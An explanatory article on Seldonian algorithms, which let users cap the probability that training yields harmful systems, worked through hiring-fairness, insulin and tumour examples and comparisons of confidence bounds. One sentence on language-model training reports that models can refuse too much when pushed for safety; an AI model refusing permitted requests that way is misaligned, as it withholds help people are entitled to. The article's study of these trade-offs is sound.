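# Seldonian algorithms and general frameworks for preventing undesirable behaviour in machine learning

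## Why training for accuracy does not prevent harm

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine-learning algorithm that lets its user define undesirable behaviour and limit the probability that training will produce a system that behaves that way. The behaviour might be unfair predictions about job applicants, dangerous doses of insulin or harmful text from a chatbot. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues introduced the idea in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) and developed it in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. As the researchers read the novel, Seldon worked with probabilities, whereas Asimov's three laws of robotics were absolute prohibitions.

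The Seldonian framework addresses a weakness in the usual way of designing learning algorithms. The weakness appears even when fitting a straight line to data, one of the simplest and most widely used methods.

### What a learning algorithm does

A learning algorithm takes in data and returns a solution, written θ. The data might be records of past job applicants, with a résumé score for each person and a measure of how well they later did the job. The solution might be a formula that predicts job performance from a résumé score, a classifier that sorts cases into categories, or a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in a sequence of decisions.

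The algorithm selects one of many possible solutions by maximising a quantity called the objective. When the task is to predict a number, the objective is usually accuracy, meaning a low mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values.

The user cares about how the solution will perform on new cases, such as next year's applicants, but nobody can compute that directly. The algorithm has only a sample, so it maximises an estimate of the objective. A solution can fit a small sample closely and still predict badly for new people. Any measure of harm is also estimated from the sample, so a system that looks harmless on the recorded cases may still cause harm on new ones.

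Three parties have a stake in the result. The designer, typically a machine-learning researcher, creates the algorithm. The user applies it to a problem and can be almost anyone; Thomas and colleagues mention a child with a LEGO robotics kit and a businessperson fitting a line in Excel. Users may be experts in medicine or hiring but know very little statistics. The third party is the people affected, such as applicants or patients, who usually have no say in what the designer or user does. In UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, the researchers argue that when a system misbehaves, people should ask how its designers could have given the user a way to avoid it, rather than blame the user.

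### The résumé example

The supplement to the *Science* paper contains an invented hiring problem simple enough to work through by hand. Applicants belong to one of two equally large groups, A and B, and each has a true aptitude, Y. Aptitudes in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. The quality of an applicant's résumé, X, equals the aptitude plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so résumés are an equally imprecise guide to aptitude in both groups.

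The user knows none of this, but has records of 1,000 past applicants and wants a straight line that predicts Y from X. The line cannot use an applicant's group, because résumés do not normally state it.

In this example, Thomas and colleagues measure discrimination by taking the average error (predicted minus true aptitude) for group A and subtracting the average error for group B. This is one of many possible definitions of fairness. It allows a model to predict higher aptitudes for A, since A's true aptitudes are higher on average, but not to make predictions that run too low for one group and too high for the other.

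With unlimited data, the line with the smallest mean squared error is ŷ = (2/3)x. Aptitude has a variance of 2 across both groups together, with one unit from the spread within each group and one from the distance between the groups' means. Noise adds another unit, giving résumé quality a variance of 3, and the best slope is the aptitude variance divided by the résumé variance. The average member of A has a résumé score of 1 and an aptitude of 1, but the line predicts 2/3, which is a third of a point too low. For the average member of B, whose score and aptitude are both −1, it predicts −2/3, a third of a point too high. The gap is −1/3 − 1/3, or about −0.67, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. The researchers also generated 10,000 separate training sets of 1,000 applicants and fitted a line to each. The average gap was again −0.67.

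The gap does not come from a fault in the data, though a user who noticed it would probably look for one there. The groups are the same size, so the algorithm is not neglecting a minority. The records are accurate, and future applicants come from the same population as past ones, so there is no bias in the records to correct. More data would not help either, because the gap would still be −0.67 with infinite data.

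The gap does not arise merely because the predictor is a straight line. Thomas and colleagues also conclude this, but they mistakenly claim that (2/3)x has the lowest squared error of any predictor, straight or curved, because their derivation replaces the two separate bell curves with a single wide one. In fact, (2/3)x is only the best *linear* predictor. The best predictor of any shape is slightly curved, x/2 + ½ tanh(x/2), and it still leaves a gap of about −0.65.

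Hiding the applicant's group does not prevent the problem, because the line never used it as an input. A user could instead fit one line to A's records and another to B's, and with enough data the gap in this example would vanish. But the user would have to know every new applicant's group and work out how much data is enough. In a variant with different distributions and only five people per group, separate lines produced an average gap of 0.42. Separate lines can also fail, even with infinite data, if the user's definition of unfairness weights over-prediction and under-prediction unequally.

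The gap actually comes from the objective. Résumés are noisy, so an excellent one is partly good luck, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is pulled back towards the overall average of 0. This lowers predictions for people of high aptitude, who are more common in group A, and raises them for people of low aptitude. For any straight line in this example, the gap equals twice the slope, minus 2, so only a slope of 1 removes it. That line has a mean squared error of 1, against 0.67 for the least-squares line. An algorithm that optimises only for accuracy will return the least-squares line, however good its data. The size of the conflict depends on the invented numbers, and there would be no gap if the two groups had the same average aptitude.

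### Penalties, and the trouble with choosing their weight

Users cannot prevent harm by removing the bad solutions from the set that the algorithm may choose from, because they do not know which solutions are bad. Nobody can tell from the weights of a neural network that controls a robot whether it would injure someone. Even in the hiring example, the user would have to know the true distribution of applicants to decide which lines are acceptable.

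The more common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective:

f(θ) = −MSE(θ) − λ|d(θ)|

Here MSE is the mean squared error, d is the gap between the groups, and λ is a weight that the user chooses. Giguere's *Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (2021) gives the general form as Accuracy(θ) − λg(θ), where g can be any measure of unsafe behaviour. The penalty disappears when λ is zero, and accuracy hardly counts when λ is very large.

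Suppose the employer will accept a gap of at most 0.1. In the simulations of Thomas and colleagues, the smallest weight that achieved this on average was about 4.9. They found it by training on 1,000 fresh data sets drawn from a population they had defined themselves, so they could calculate the true gap every time. A real employer has one data set and cannot calculate the true gap. In the 2017 version of the paper, Thomas and colleagues consider a user whose choice of weight is wrong by a factor of two. At a weight of 2.45 the gap is well above 0.1, and at 9.8 it is small enough but the predictions are needlessly inaccurate.

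The figure of 4.9 needs some caution, because solving the printed formula by hand, for unlimited data, gives a threshold of 0.85. The argument also holds at 0.85. Halving that value leaves a gap of about 0.38, while doubling it removes the gap completely but lowers accuracy more than the employer's request required. Knowledge of hiring would not lead an employer to either 4.9 or 0.85.

The employer could instead specify the tolerance, ε, directly. In the example, ε is the largest acceptable difference in average error, measured in the same units as the aptitude scores. An employer can reasonably judge whether a tenth of a point is tolerable. The effect of λ, by contrast, depends on the size of the squared error, which the user would need further data analysis to find out. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the same advantage for a different kind of guarantee, where the user states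 a limit such as "at most 5%" and has no abstract penalty coefficients to tune.

Penalty coefficients can also be hard to tune for neural networks. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a network that had to have at least half of its weights set to zero. Finding a suitable coefficient by systematic search took seven complete training runs. In a second test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Of 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average near 50% and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, so none landed on the target. The same 20 values then served as step sizes for a method that adjusts the coefficient during training until the constraint holds, and 15 of them worked. That method reached 84% accuracy at the target, against 74% for the penalty that came closest to it. *Position*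 acknowledges that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that worked.

In some problems, no penalty coefficient gives the right answer, however fine the search. Ramirez and colleagues give an example: minimize cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The right answer is the point where sin(x) just reaches the limit. If a penalty on sin(x) replaces the limit, any coefficient below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, and any coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, which is stricter than necessary. At exactly 1, these two wrong answers tie. The penalty fails because of the way the trade-off between the two quantities curves, and there is no general guarantee that training a neural network avoids trade-offs of this shape.

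Another objection to penalty coefficients is that they make companies harder to hold accountable. Anyone can see when a company raises a limit it has published. Lowering a penalty coefficient looks like routine tuning, even though the effect on the people concerned may be the same.

Stating a tolerance is not enough, because the algorithm computes the gap from its sample. A line can show no gap in a small sample and still discriminate heavily among new applicants. A large λ does not prevent this, and neither does a constraint that the algorithm checks only on its training data, as Ramirez and colleagues concede. The Seldonian framework therefore also limits the probability that the solution exceeds the tolerance on new cases.

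### When trading off is the right approach

Multi-objective methods treat accuracy and the avoidance of harm as separate goals and compute the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions where improving on one goal means doing worse on another. The frontier is useful, but someone still has to pick a point on it, and in the hiring example that amounts to picking λ again.

Sometimes the user should choose a trade-off between objectives, and Thomas and colleagues do not want to replace the methods that allow this. They use the treatment of type 1 diabetes to show when such trade-offs are appropriate. A treatment policy sets how much insulin a person injects before a meal. It should keep blood sugar near its ideal level and preferably use little insulin, because high insulin levels over many years have drawbacks of their own. These two aims can be traded against each other. But dangerously low blood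 sugar can cause confusion, coma and death, so the researchers would not let an algorithm accept more of it in return for a better average. Because no policy can rule it out with certainty, they limit the probability that a new policy makes it more frequent.

Ramirez and colleagues make much the same distinction. They recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would imply a sharper boundary than the problem has. The choice between a penalty and a constraint therefore depends on a judgement about the harm, which the user has to make before training starts.

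### The harms in view, and those out of reach

Language models raise a similar difficulty. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, list misinformation, toxic language and help with dangerous activities among the harms to avoid. Developers commonly train a model on human judgements of its answers, often using a single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The model can then refuse too much if they push for safety, or give unsafe answers if they push for helpfulness.

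In the hiring, insulin and text examples, a person can recognise the harm when it occurs without knowing which solutions would cause it. The framework addresses this situation. Thomas and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim to give machines a sense of morality or human-like values, or to prevent harms that the user never considered. For example, an employer might limit only the gap in average errors between groups. That constraint would still hold if the predictions for one group were right on average but wildly wrong for individuals.

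## The Seldonian framework: constraints on the algorithm, not on its output

The usual approach to machine learning starts with a goal for the algorithm: find the solution θ with the highest objective. Thomas and colleagues start with a goal for the designer, which is to find a good algorithm. They write this goal as a *Seldonian optimization problem*, named after Hari Seldon because its constraints are probabilistic:

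maximise f(a) over all algorithms a in A,

subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each i = 1, …, n

The symbols have the following meanings.

- D is the whole training set, such as the records of all 1,000 past applicants in the hiring example.
- a is a learning algorithm, and a(D) is the solution that results from training on D.
- A is the set of algorithms that the designer considers.
- f(a) measures how useful an algorithm is. For regression, it could be the accuracy that the algorithm's solutions achieve on average.
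- gᵢ is a constraint function, the user's measure of one kind of undesirable behaviour. It assigns a number to every solution, and a number above zero means that the solution behaves unacceptably.
- δᵢ is the failure probability, the largest acceptable chance that training returns a solution with gᵢ above zero.
- n is the number of constraints, which may be zero.

The training data D is the only source of randomness. An employer has one set of records, but the same population of applicants could have produced many others, and each would have led to a slightly different line. So a(D) and g(a(D)) are both random. Some algorithms also use random numbers, for instance to set a neural network's starting weights, and the definition includes those numbers in D. For any particular solution θ, g(θ) is a fixed number, though the user usually cannot know it.

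In the hiring example, an employer who accepts a gap of at most 0.1 between the groups' average errors would set g(θ) = |d(θ)| − 0.1, and might choose a δ of 5%. The gap for a line of slope s is 2s − 2, so a line is acceptable (g ≤ 0) only if its slope is between 0.95 and 1.05. The least-squares line has a slope of 2/3, which gives a g of about 0.57. The most accurate acceptable line has a slope of 0.95 and a mean squared error of about 0.91. An algorithm satisfies the employer's constraint if it returns an acceptable slope for at least 95% of the training sets that the population could produce. The employer supplies only the definition of the gap, the limit of 0.1 and the δ of 5%, and does not need to know any of these slopes.

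With very little data, no algorithm could return a solution and still satisfy a strict constraint. The framework therefore lets the algorithm return No Solution Found (NSF) instead, and sets g(NSF) ≤ 0 by definition, so NSF never counts as undesirable behaviour. An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy every constraint but be useless, so f should give it a low score. NSF makes sense when there is a fallback, such as the insulin policy a doctor has already prescribed. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the framework may not suit problems where the system has to make a new decision every time.

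Finding the best possible algorithm is generally intractable. To count as Seldonian, an algorithm only has to satisfy the constraints while attempting to do well on f.

### Three steps, and a shift of burden

The designer first states the goal as an optimization problem, which means choosing f, the set A and what the data will contain.

The second step is to define an interface through which users state their own g. The designer decides which kinds of g the algorithm will accept. Users must be able to specify one without knowing the distribution of the data, or even the value of g for a single solution. A tutorial from UMass suggests letting users supply a formula that estimates g from data, label the outcomes they consider harmful, or write an expression using familiar quantities such as false-positive rates.

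In the third step, the designer builds an algorithm that satisfies the constraints for every g the interface accepts. The usual method trains one candidate solution and then checks it with a safety test on data held back from training.

This order of work moves the responsibility for preventing harm from the user to the designer. Because the constraints apply to the algorithm rather than to its solutions, the designer has to satisfy them before any user applies the algorithm to data, and users don't have to work out which solutions are acceptable. This makes the designer's job harder. Giguere notes, for example, that data held back for testing cannot help train the candidate solution, and that a flexible interface lets users ask for something no solution can satisfy.

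Users still have to decide what counts as harm. For insulin treatment, Thomas and colleagues ask whether harm should be measured by the time spent with low blood sugar, or whether severe episodes should count for more. They also ask whether a slight increase in mild episodes is acceptable in return for a significant fall in high blood sugar, and how to define "slight", "mild" and "significant" numerically. A doctor is better placed than an algorithm designer to answer these questions, but they are not easy for a doctor either.

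### Why two simpler formulations fail

A search over solutions could require the chosen θ to be safe with high probability, Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ, where S is the set of safe solutions, but nothing in this expression is random. In the hiring example, a line with a slope of 0.9 has a gap of −0.2, which breaks the employer's limit whatever the sample looks like, so the probability that this line is safe is 0. For a slope of 1 it is 1, and no line has a probability of 0.95. The requirement therefore amounts to "choose a solution from S", and the user does not know S.

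The second formulation uses probability to mean confidence, as people do when they talk about a 95% chance that something is safe. It chooses the best solution among those that, given the data, are safe with at least 95% confidence. Thomas and colleagues object that the set of permitted solutions would then vary with the sample, although the designer's goals do not, and, more seriously, that errors accumulate.

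Suppose 100 of the possible solutions are unsafe, and a test wrongly passes each of them with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that the test catches all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 99%. Each test is as reliable as the user asked, but the algorithm then picks the passing solution with the highest objective value. Unsafe solutions often score well, as in the hiring example, where the most accurate lines are all discriminatory.

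Real tests often share the same data, so they are not independent and the figure could be lower. Thomas and colleagues show that, in general, the probability of returning an unsafe solution can be as high as δ times the number of possible solutions, up to a maximum of 1. At a δ of 5%, 20 solutions are enough to reach that maximum, and a neural network has far more possible settings.

This objection applies to confidence that comes from testing each solution separately, but it is weaker against a Bayesian calculation, which uses the data to update a prior distribution over possible states of the world. If the prior were correct, selecting a solution afterwards would not raise the average failure rate above δ. But someone would have to supply the prior, and users who know little about their data's distribution are poorly placed to do so.

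The Seldonian constraint avoids both problems because it applies to a(D), the solution the algorithm returns. The probability that this solution is unacceptable must be at most δ, however many solutions the algorithm examines before choosing it.

### What δ limits

It is easy to mistake δ for the rate at which a system causes harm once it is in use. Thomas and colleagues separate the two with the example of a neural network that classifies tumours as benign or malignant. The harm is a false negative, where the network classifies a malignant tumour as benign, and the user wants the probability of this to be at most 0.1%. Taking that as a share of malignant tumours, the constraint function is:

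g(θ) = (share of malignant tumours that θ classifies as benign) − 0.001

Suppose the user also sets δ to 5%. In use, a classifier exactly at the 0.1% limit would miss about ten of every 10,000 malignant tumours. The 5% applies to training, so if many hospitals drew separate training sets from the same population and ran the same algorithm, at most about 5% of them would get a classifier that misses more than 0.1% of malignant tumours. Each hospital's classifier either meets the limit or doesn't, and δ is not the chance that it will misdiagnose the next patient.

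The value of δ also does not limit how bad an unacceptable classifier can be. A classifier that misses 0.2% of malignant tumours and one that misses all of them each count as one failure. In the worst case, 95% of trainings give a miss rate of 0.1% and the other 5% give a miss rate of 100%, so the average is about 5.1%. A user worried about this could choose a much smaller δ or add a second constraint, such as allowing the miss rate to exceed 2% in at most one training in 10,000.

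Because NSF counts as acceptable, δ is a share of all trainings, including those that return no solution. If an algorithm returns NSF for 90% of training sets, a good solution for 5% and a bad one for 5%, it satisfies a constraint with a δ of 5%, even though half of the solutions it returns are bad. *Conformal Policy Control* describes the guarantee as a high-probability statement about the deployed policy, which is accurate only if the policy that stays in place after NSF is acceptable.

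The guarantee also covers only one run of the algorithm, on data from the population in which the solution will be used. Thomas and colleagues point out that over k runs, the probability of getting at least one bad solution can rise to kδ. A hospital that retrained its classifier ten times with a δ of 5% could face a 50% chance of getting at least one bad classifier. They suggest a version of the framework that would hold this probability to δ over any number of runs, but leave it to future work.

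### Separate and joint constraints

Risks add up in the same way when a user sets several constraints at once. In the optimization problem, "for each i" stands outside the probability, so the guarantee covers each constraint separately, not all of them together. Suppose a user limits both low and high blood sugar, with a δ of 5% for each. Up to 5% of training runs will break a constraint if the two always fail on the same training sets, and up to 10% if they never fail together. With 20 such constraints, every training run could break one.

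A user who needs two constraints, g′ and g″, to hold at once can combine them into one. In the 2017 version of their paper, Thomas and colleagues do this with a function that equals 0 when both hold and 1 otherwise. Taking the larger of g′ and g″ has the same effect, and also shows how far a solution is from the limit. Another option is to divide δ between the constraints. Even the hiring example needs this, because limiting the absolute gap to 0.1 means that the gap must be neither above 0.1 nor below −0.1, which is two constraints. Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithms check each side with half of δ.

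### Which harms can g express?

In principle, g can be any function that assigns a number to a solution. Thomas and colleagues remark that most existing learning algorithms could count as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian, since the framework includes ordinary machine learning as a special case. In practice, the framework can address a harm only if an algorithm can use a limited amount of data to show that g is probably at or below zero.

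The easiest harms to handle are those a person can count. Let h equal 1 when a solution causes the harm in a case and 0 when it does not. Then g(θ) = E[h] − τ, where E[h] is the average of h over the population and τ is the tolerance. This covers dangerous episodes of low blood sugar and predictions that miss the true value by more than some margin. Averaging h over only some of the cases can limit a rate within a group, such as the share of creditworthy women whom a lender's classifier rejects.

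Many definitions of fairness compare groups, and a single average cannot express them. Early Seldonian algorithms could handle a difference between two groups by pairing each man in the data at random with a woman, but this wasted data. They had no similar method for ratios. Giguere therefore lets g combine several averages using arithmetic, absolute values, minima and maxima. One example is the "80% rule" from American employment practice, under which one group's rate of favourable decisions must be at least 80% of the other's. If r₁ and r₂ are the two rates, the constraint function is:

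g(θ) = 0.8 − min(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

If a classifier approves 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher is 0.6, so g is 0.2 and the classifier is unacceptable. If it approved 45% of women, g would be −0.1 and the classifier would be acceptable.

Giguere's method can also express definitions that limit the difference in approval rates, false-positive rates or false-negative rates, or the sum of the last two differences. A classifier can satisfy one of these definitions and violate another, and which one is right for a given decision cannot be determined by mathematics alone. More complicated definitions also tend to need more data. If the formula contains k averages, the algorithm has to bound each one with a failure probability of δ/k. It then combines the bounds as if the averages could vary independently, which makes the result too cautious when they move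 together.

Some harms are easier to define as a change from current practice. For policies, Thomas and colleagues use g(θ) = E[r′(H)|θ₀] − E[r′(H)|θ], where θ₀ is the existing policy and H is the record of what happens when a policy is in use. The user could set r′ to −1 if the harm occurs in H and 0 otherwise. Then g is the probability of harm under the new policy minus the probability under the old one, so it is positive whenever the new policy is more dangerous. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, gives the example of an insulin pump update that must not cause more low blood sugar than the previous version.

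A constraint like this allows a new policy to do as much harm as the baseline policy did. *TAME* (2026), a paper on systems that repeatedly improve themselves, notes that methods of this type certify only the policy that a single step returns. If there are several objectives and each new policy becomes the baseline for the next, losses can accumulate over repeated updates. Comparing every new policy with the same fixed baseline is safer.

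### Tail risks, and harms that resist a number

Averages can also hide rare disasters. One insulin policy might cause 10 minutes of low blood sugar every day, while another causes none on 99 days and 1,000 minutes on the hundredth. Both average 10 minutes a day. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over only the worst share of outcomes. For the worst 1% of days, it is 10 minutes under the first policy and 1,000 under the second.

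Giguere's method can technically represent CVaR, though Giguere recommends special bounds for it. It cannot represent variance, which is an average that depends on another average. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, the toolkit's built-in measures bound averages, and developers have to write their own code for anything else.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, offer a more general way to bound such measures for policies. They use records collected under an old policy to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under a new one. Each record gets a weight ρ, which is how likely the new policy was to produce that sequence of decisions and results, divided by how likely the old policy was. The estimated probability of an outcome no greater than ν is then

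F̂(ν) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ · 1{Gᵢ ≤ ν}

where n is here the number of records, Gᵢ is the total score of record i, and the last term equals 1 if that score is at most ν and 0 otherwise. Chandak and colleagues compute upper and lower limits on this probability at several values of ν. A cumulative probability can never fall as ν rises, so these limits confine the entire curve to a band. To bound CVaR, variance or a median, they search the band for the curve that gives the worst value. The true curve lies inside the band with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so the bounds on all these measures hold together.

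A designer could use these bounds in a safety test only if the records include the probability with which the old policy chose each action, and the old policy had a reasonable chance of taking every action that the new one might take. The variance of the estimates also grows exponentially with the number of decisions in a sequence, so the bounds may be too wide to use for long treatments.

Some requirements are hard to write as mathematics. Hoag and colleagues mention a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger, and acknowledge that a non-expert would struggle to write an expression that rules this out. Labelling outcomes partly solves this. People could watch recordings of games and mark those in which the robot hurt someone, and g would be the frequency of marked games minus a tolerance. But constraining rare harms this way takes a lot of data. Even 3,000 games without an injury would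 show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot injures someone in fewer than about one game in 1,000.

Labelling also requires the harm to appear in the records. If a hiring system discourages some people from applying, the company's applicant data will not include them, and a g computed from that data cannot measure the harm to them.

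## How the safety test works and what it proves

Most Seldonian algorithms train one candidate solution on part of the data and then test it on the rest. Thomas and colleagues use this design for regression and classification, and Chittepu and colleagues use it for language models. The algorithm has four steps:

1. It splits the data D into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
2. It uses D₁ to choose a candidate solution, θc.
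3. It uses D₂ to calculate U, an upper confidence bound on g(θc). If the bound is valid, the true value of g(θc) exceeds U with a probability of at most δ.
4. It returns θc if U is at or below zero. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

Putting more data in D₁ gives a better candidate but leaves less in D₂, which loosens the bound. The regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues trains on 20% of the data and tests on 80%. They leave open whether an algorithm could find a better split by moving records across a few at a time. *SNPL* (2025) avoids the split by learning and evaluating a policy on the same data. It uses a training method whose output changes very little when any one record changes. This limits how closely the policy can fit random quirks in the sample, so a correction to the bound can account for the reuse of data.

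### Choosing a candidate that is likely to pass

Even the most accurate solution is useless if it fails the safety test, so candidate selection predicts the test result for each solution it considers. It estimates g from D₁ and adds the margin for error that the safety test would add for a dataset the size of D₂. It uses no other information about D₂.

In the regression algorithm, a solution that seems likely to pass gets its mean squared error as its score, and lower scores are better. A solution that seems likely to fail gets a score of b² + U′ − ε, where b is the largest possible prediction error, U′ is the predicted bound on the gap between the groups, and ε is the user's tolerance. No solution can have a mean squared error above b², so every predicted failure scores worse than every predicted pass. A predicted failure's score improves as U′ falls towards ε, which steers the search towards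 solutions that might pass.

These predictions tend to be optimistic, because the search favours solutions that happen to look harmless on D₁. When Thomas and colleagues use Student's t-test, they double the predicted margin to avoid too many NSFs. They do not know whether doubling is always enough for the algorithm to find an acceptable solution, if one exists, as the data grow. They warn that the search takes much more computation than ordinary least squares, which could matter for very large data sets.

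The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* shows a complete run on 1,000 invented data points. The task is to fit a line with the lowest possible mean squared error, but the error must be at most 2.0 and at least 1.25, each with a δ of 10%. The best line has an error of about 1, so the artificial lower limit conflicts with the objective. The software trained on 400 points and tested the candidate on the other 600, where its error was about 1.61. The confidence bounds on the true error were about 1.49 and 1.73, so the line passed both constraints and the software returned it.

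### Why an unsafe solution rarely passes

The proof is short. Take any particular D₁. The candidate θc is then fixed, and g(θc) is a single number.

- If g(θc) ≤ 0, the algorithm returns either an acceptable solution or NSF, which counts as acceptable.
- If g(θc) > 0, the algorithm returns θc only when U ≤ 0. In that case U is below the true value of g(θc), and a valid bound is that low with a probability of at most δ.

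So for every possible D₁, the probability of returning an unsafe solution is at most δ, and the same limit must hold overall. More precisely:

Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ δ × Pr(g(θc) > 0) ≤ δ

The failure rate is well below δ if candidate selection rarely picks an unsafe solution. The proof does not depend on how the algorithm found the candidate or how many alternatives it considered, so a designer can replace a linear model with a neural network without a new proof.

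The argument also covers several constraints at once. An unsafe candidate breaks at least one constraint, and it can pass only if the bound for that constraint is wrong. If each constraint has a δ of 5%, the chance of returning a solution that breaks any of them is at most 5%. This guarantee is stronger than the definition of a Seldonian algorithm requires. Thomas and colleagues are therefore more cautious than this test needs when they halve δ to limit the hiring gap in both directions.

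When the candidate is unsafe, the proof relies on the bound, which is valid only under three conditions. The held-back cases must not have influenced the choice of candidate. They must also be independent of each other. For example, 1,000 meal records from 20 patients contain much less information than one record from each of 1,000 patients, and a formula that treats them as independent will give too low a bound. The cases must also represent the population in which people will use the solution, so the proof does not cover distribution shift.

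*When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (2026) shows what can happen when test data influence the choice. Its method chooses which constraints to enforce when planning the operation of electricity networks, and is meant to miss a relevant one in at most 5% of new cases. The method is not Seldonian, but it also needs separate data for choosing and certifying. When the researchers used the same data for both, the miss rate was 16.4%.

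### A worked example

Suppose a user will accept harmful outcomes in at most 5% of cases and sets δ to 5%. The candidate causes harm in 30 of 1,000 held-back cases, or 3%, but the true rate could be higher.

Hoeffding's inequality gives this upper bound on the true rate:

h̄ + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here h̄ is the observed average, m is the number of held-back cases, and b is the range of possible values, which is 1 for a harm that either happens or doesn't. The margin is √(2.996/2,000), or about 0.039, so the bound is about 6.9%. Subtracting the 5% tolerance gives a U of about 0.019, which is above zero, so the algorithm returns NSF.

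Student's t-test gives a different bound:

h̄ + t × s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the sample, about 0.171, and t is about 1.65, the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The margin is now only 0.009 and the bound is about 3.9%, so the candidate passes.

The two bounds differ because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the outcomes, so its margin must allow for outcomes as variable as coin tosses, which have a standard deviation of 0.5. The t-test uses the variation in the sample, which is much smaller. At the same observed rate of 3%, the Hoeffding bound would fall to 5% only with about 3,750 held-back cases.

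The t-test gets its tighter bound by assuming that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is never exactly true when harm is recorded as yes or no. With 1,000 cases the error is small. A solution with a true harm rate of 5%, right at the limit, would get a bound below 5% about 6% of the time. With little data the error can be serious. If the true rate is 6% and only 20 cases are held back, there is a 29% chance that none of them shows any harm. The sample then has no variation, so the t bound is zero and the unsafe solution passes.

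### Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian?

An algorithm that uses Hoeffding's inequality is Seldonian, because the bound holds for any distribution within the stated range. One that uses the t-test is quasi-Seldonian.

Thomas and colleagues defend quasi-Seldonian algorithms on practical grounds, pointing out that a true guarantee may need more data than anyone has and that scientists routinely rely on t-tests, even in high-risk medical research. The UMass tutorial builds a quasi-Seldonian algorithm for this reason, and the Seldonian Toolkit example also uses the t-test.

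The case for Seldonian algorithms is that users get the δ they asked for, but users of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm may not know which of its assumptions are false or how much those assumptions matter for their data. Thomas and colleagues want researchers to state these assumptions clearly. They also object to calling a t-test algorithm Seldonian on the condition that people apply it only to normally distributed averages, because real averages are only approximately normal.

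For yes/no harms, users can often avoid this choice. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, so it needs no normal approximation. Maurer and Pontil's bound of 2009 works for any outcome with a known range. It uses the variance of the sample, as the t-test does, but adds enough to the margin to keep the guarantee. In the worked example, the four bounds compare as follows:

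| Bound | Upper limit from 30 harms in 1,000 cases | Result | Cases needed at an observed rate of 3% | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 6.9% | NSF | about 3,750 | Yes |
| Maurer–Pontil | 5.3% | NSF | about 1,250 | Yes |
| Clopper–Pearson | 4.0% | Pass | about 350 | Yes, for yes/no harms |
| Student's t | 3.9% | Pass | about 200 | No |

The Clopper–Pearson bound is almost as tight as the t bound here, and its guarantee actually holds. The two bounds differ more when there is less data. If 6 of 200 cases are harmful, the t bound is just under 5% and the candidate passes, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 5.8% and the candidate fails.

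### Rare harms need a lot of data

Suppose a candidate causes no harm at all in m held-back cases. If its true harm rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ᵐ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to δ:

p = 1 − δ^(1/m) ≈ ln(1/δ) / m

For a δ of 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/m. A limit of one injury in 1,000 chess games therefore required about 3,000 games without an injury. A limit of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean cases. Hoeffding's inequality is a very poor choice here because it would require about 1.5 million clean cases even for the limit of one in 1,000.

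A safe candidate can still fail the test, even when there is enough data for a clean record to pass. If the limit is one harmful case in 1,000, a candidate that causes harm in one case in 2,000 is twice as safe as required, but it would get through 3,000 cases without causing harm only about 22% of the time. To pass reliably, a candidate has to be much safer than the limit, or the user needs much more data.

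Reducing δ takes relatively little extra data. Lowering it from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the number of clean cases needed by only 2.3, while making the tolerance ten times as strict multiplies it by ten. A user with limited data can therefore often be very confident about a moderate limit, but not even fairly confident about a very strict one.

### Tighter bounds for small samples

Many harms, such as financial losses or minutes of low blood sugar, are matters of degree, so the Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to them. In *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) look for bounds that are both guaranteed and tight for such harms. They give an example of a skewed distribution in which the average of 80 cases is still visibly non-normal, although the t-test is commonly considered reliable with more than 30. Skewed estimates are common when algorithms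 use old records to evaluate a new policy.

They start from a bound that Anderson published in 1969. It uses the same kind of band as Chandak and colleagues' method, and takes the highest average that any distribution inside the band could have. Anderson's bound is never looser than Hoeffding's at the usual confidence levels. It is usually tighter than Maurer and Pontil's, except when the outcomes vary very little compared with their possible range.

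Phan and colleagues improve on this by using the fact that, for any continuous distribution, the shares of the population below each sample value behave like random numbers between 0 and 1. They work out the highest average that each possible set of such numbers would allow, and set the bound so that at least 95% of these averages are at or below it. They prove that the bound is valid for every sample size and that one version is never looser than Anderson's. For yes/no harms, it gives the same answer as Clopper–Pearson.

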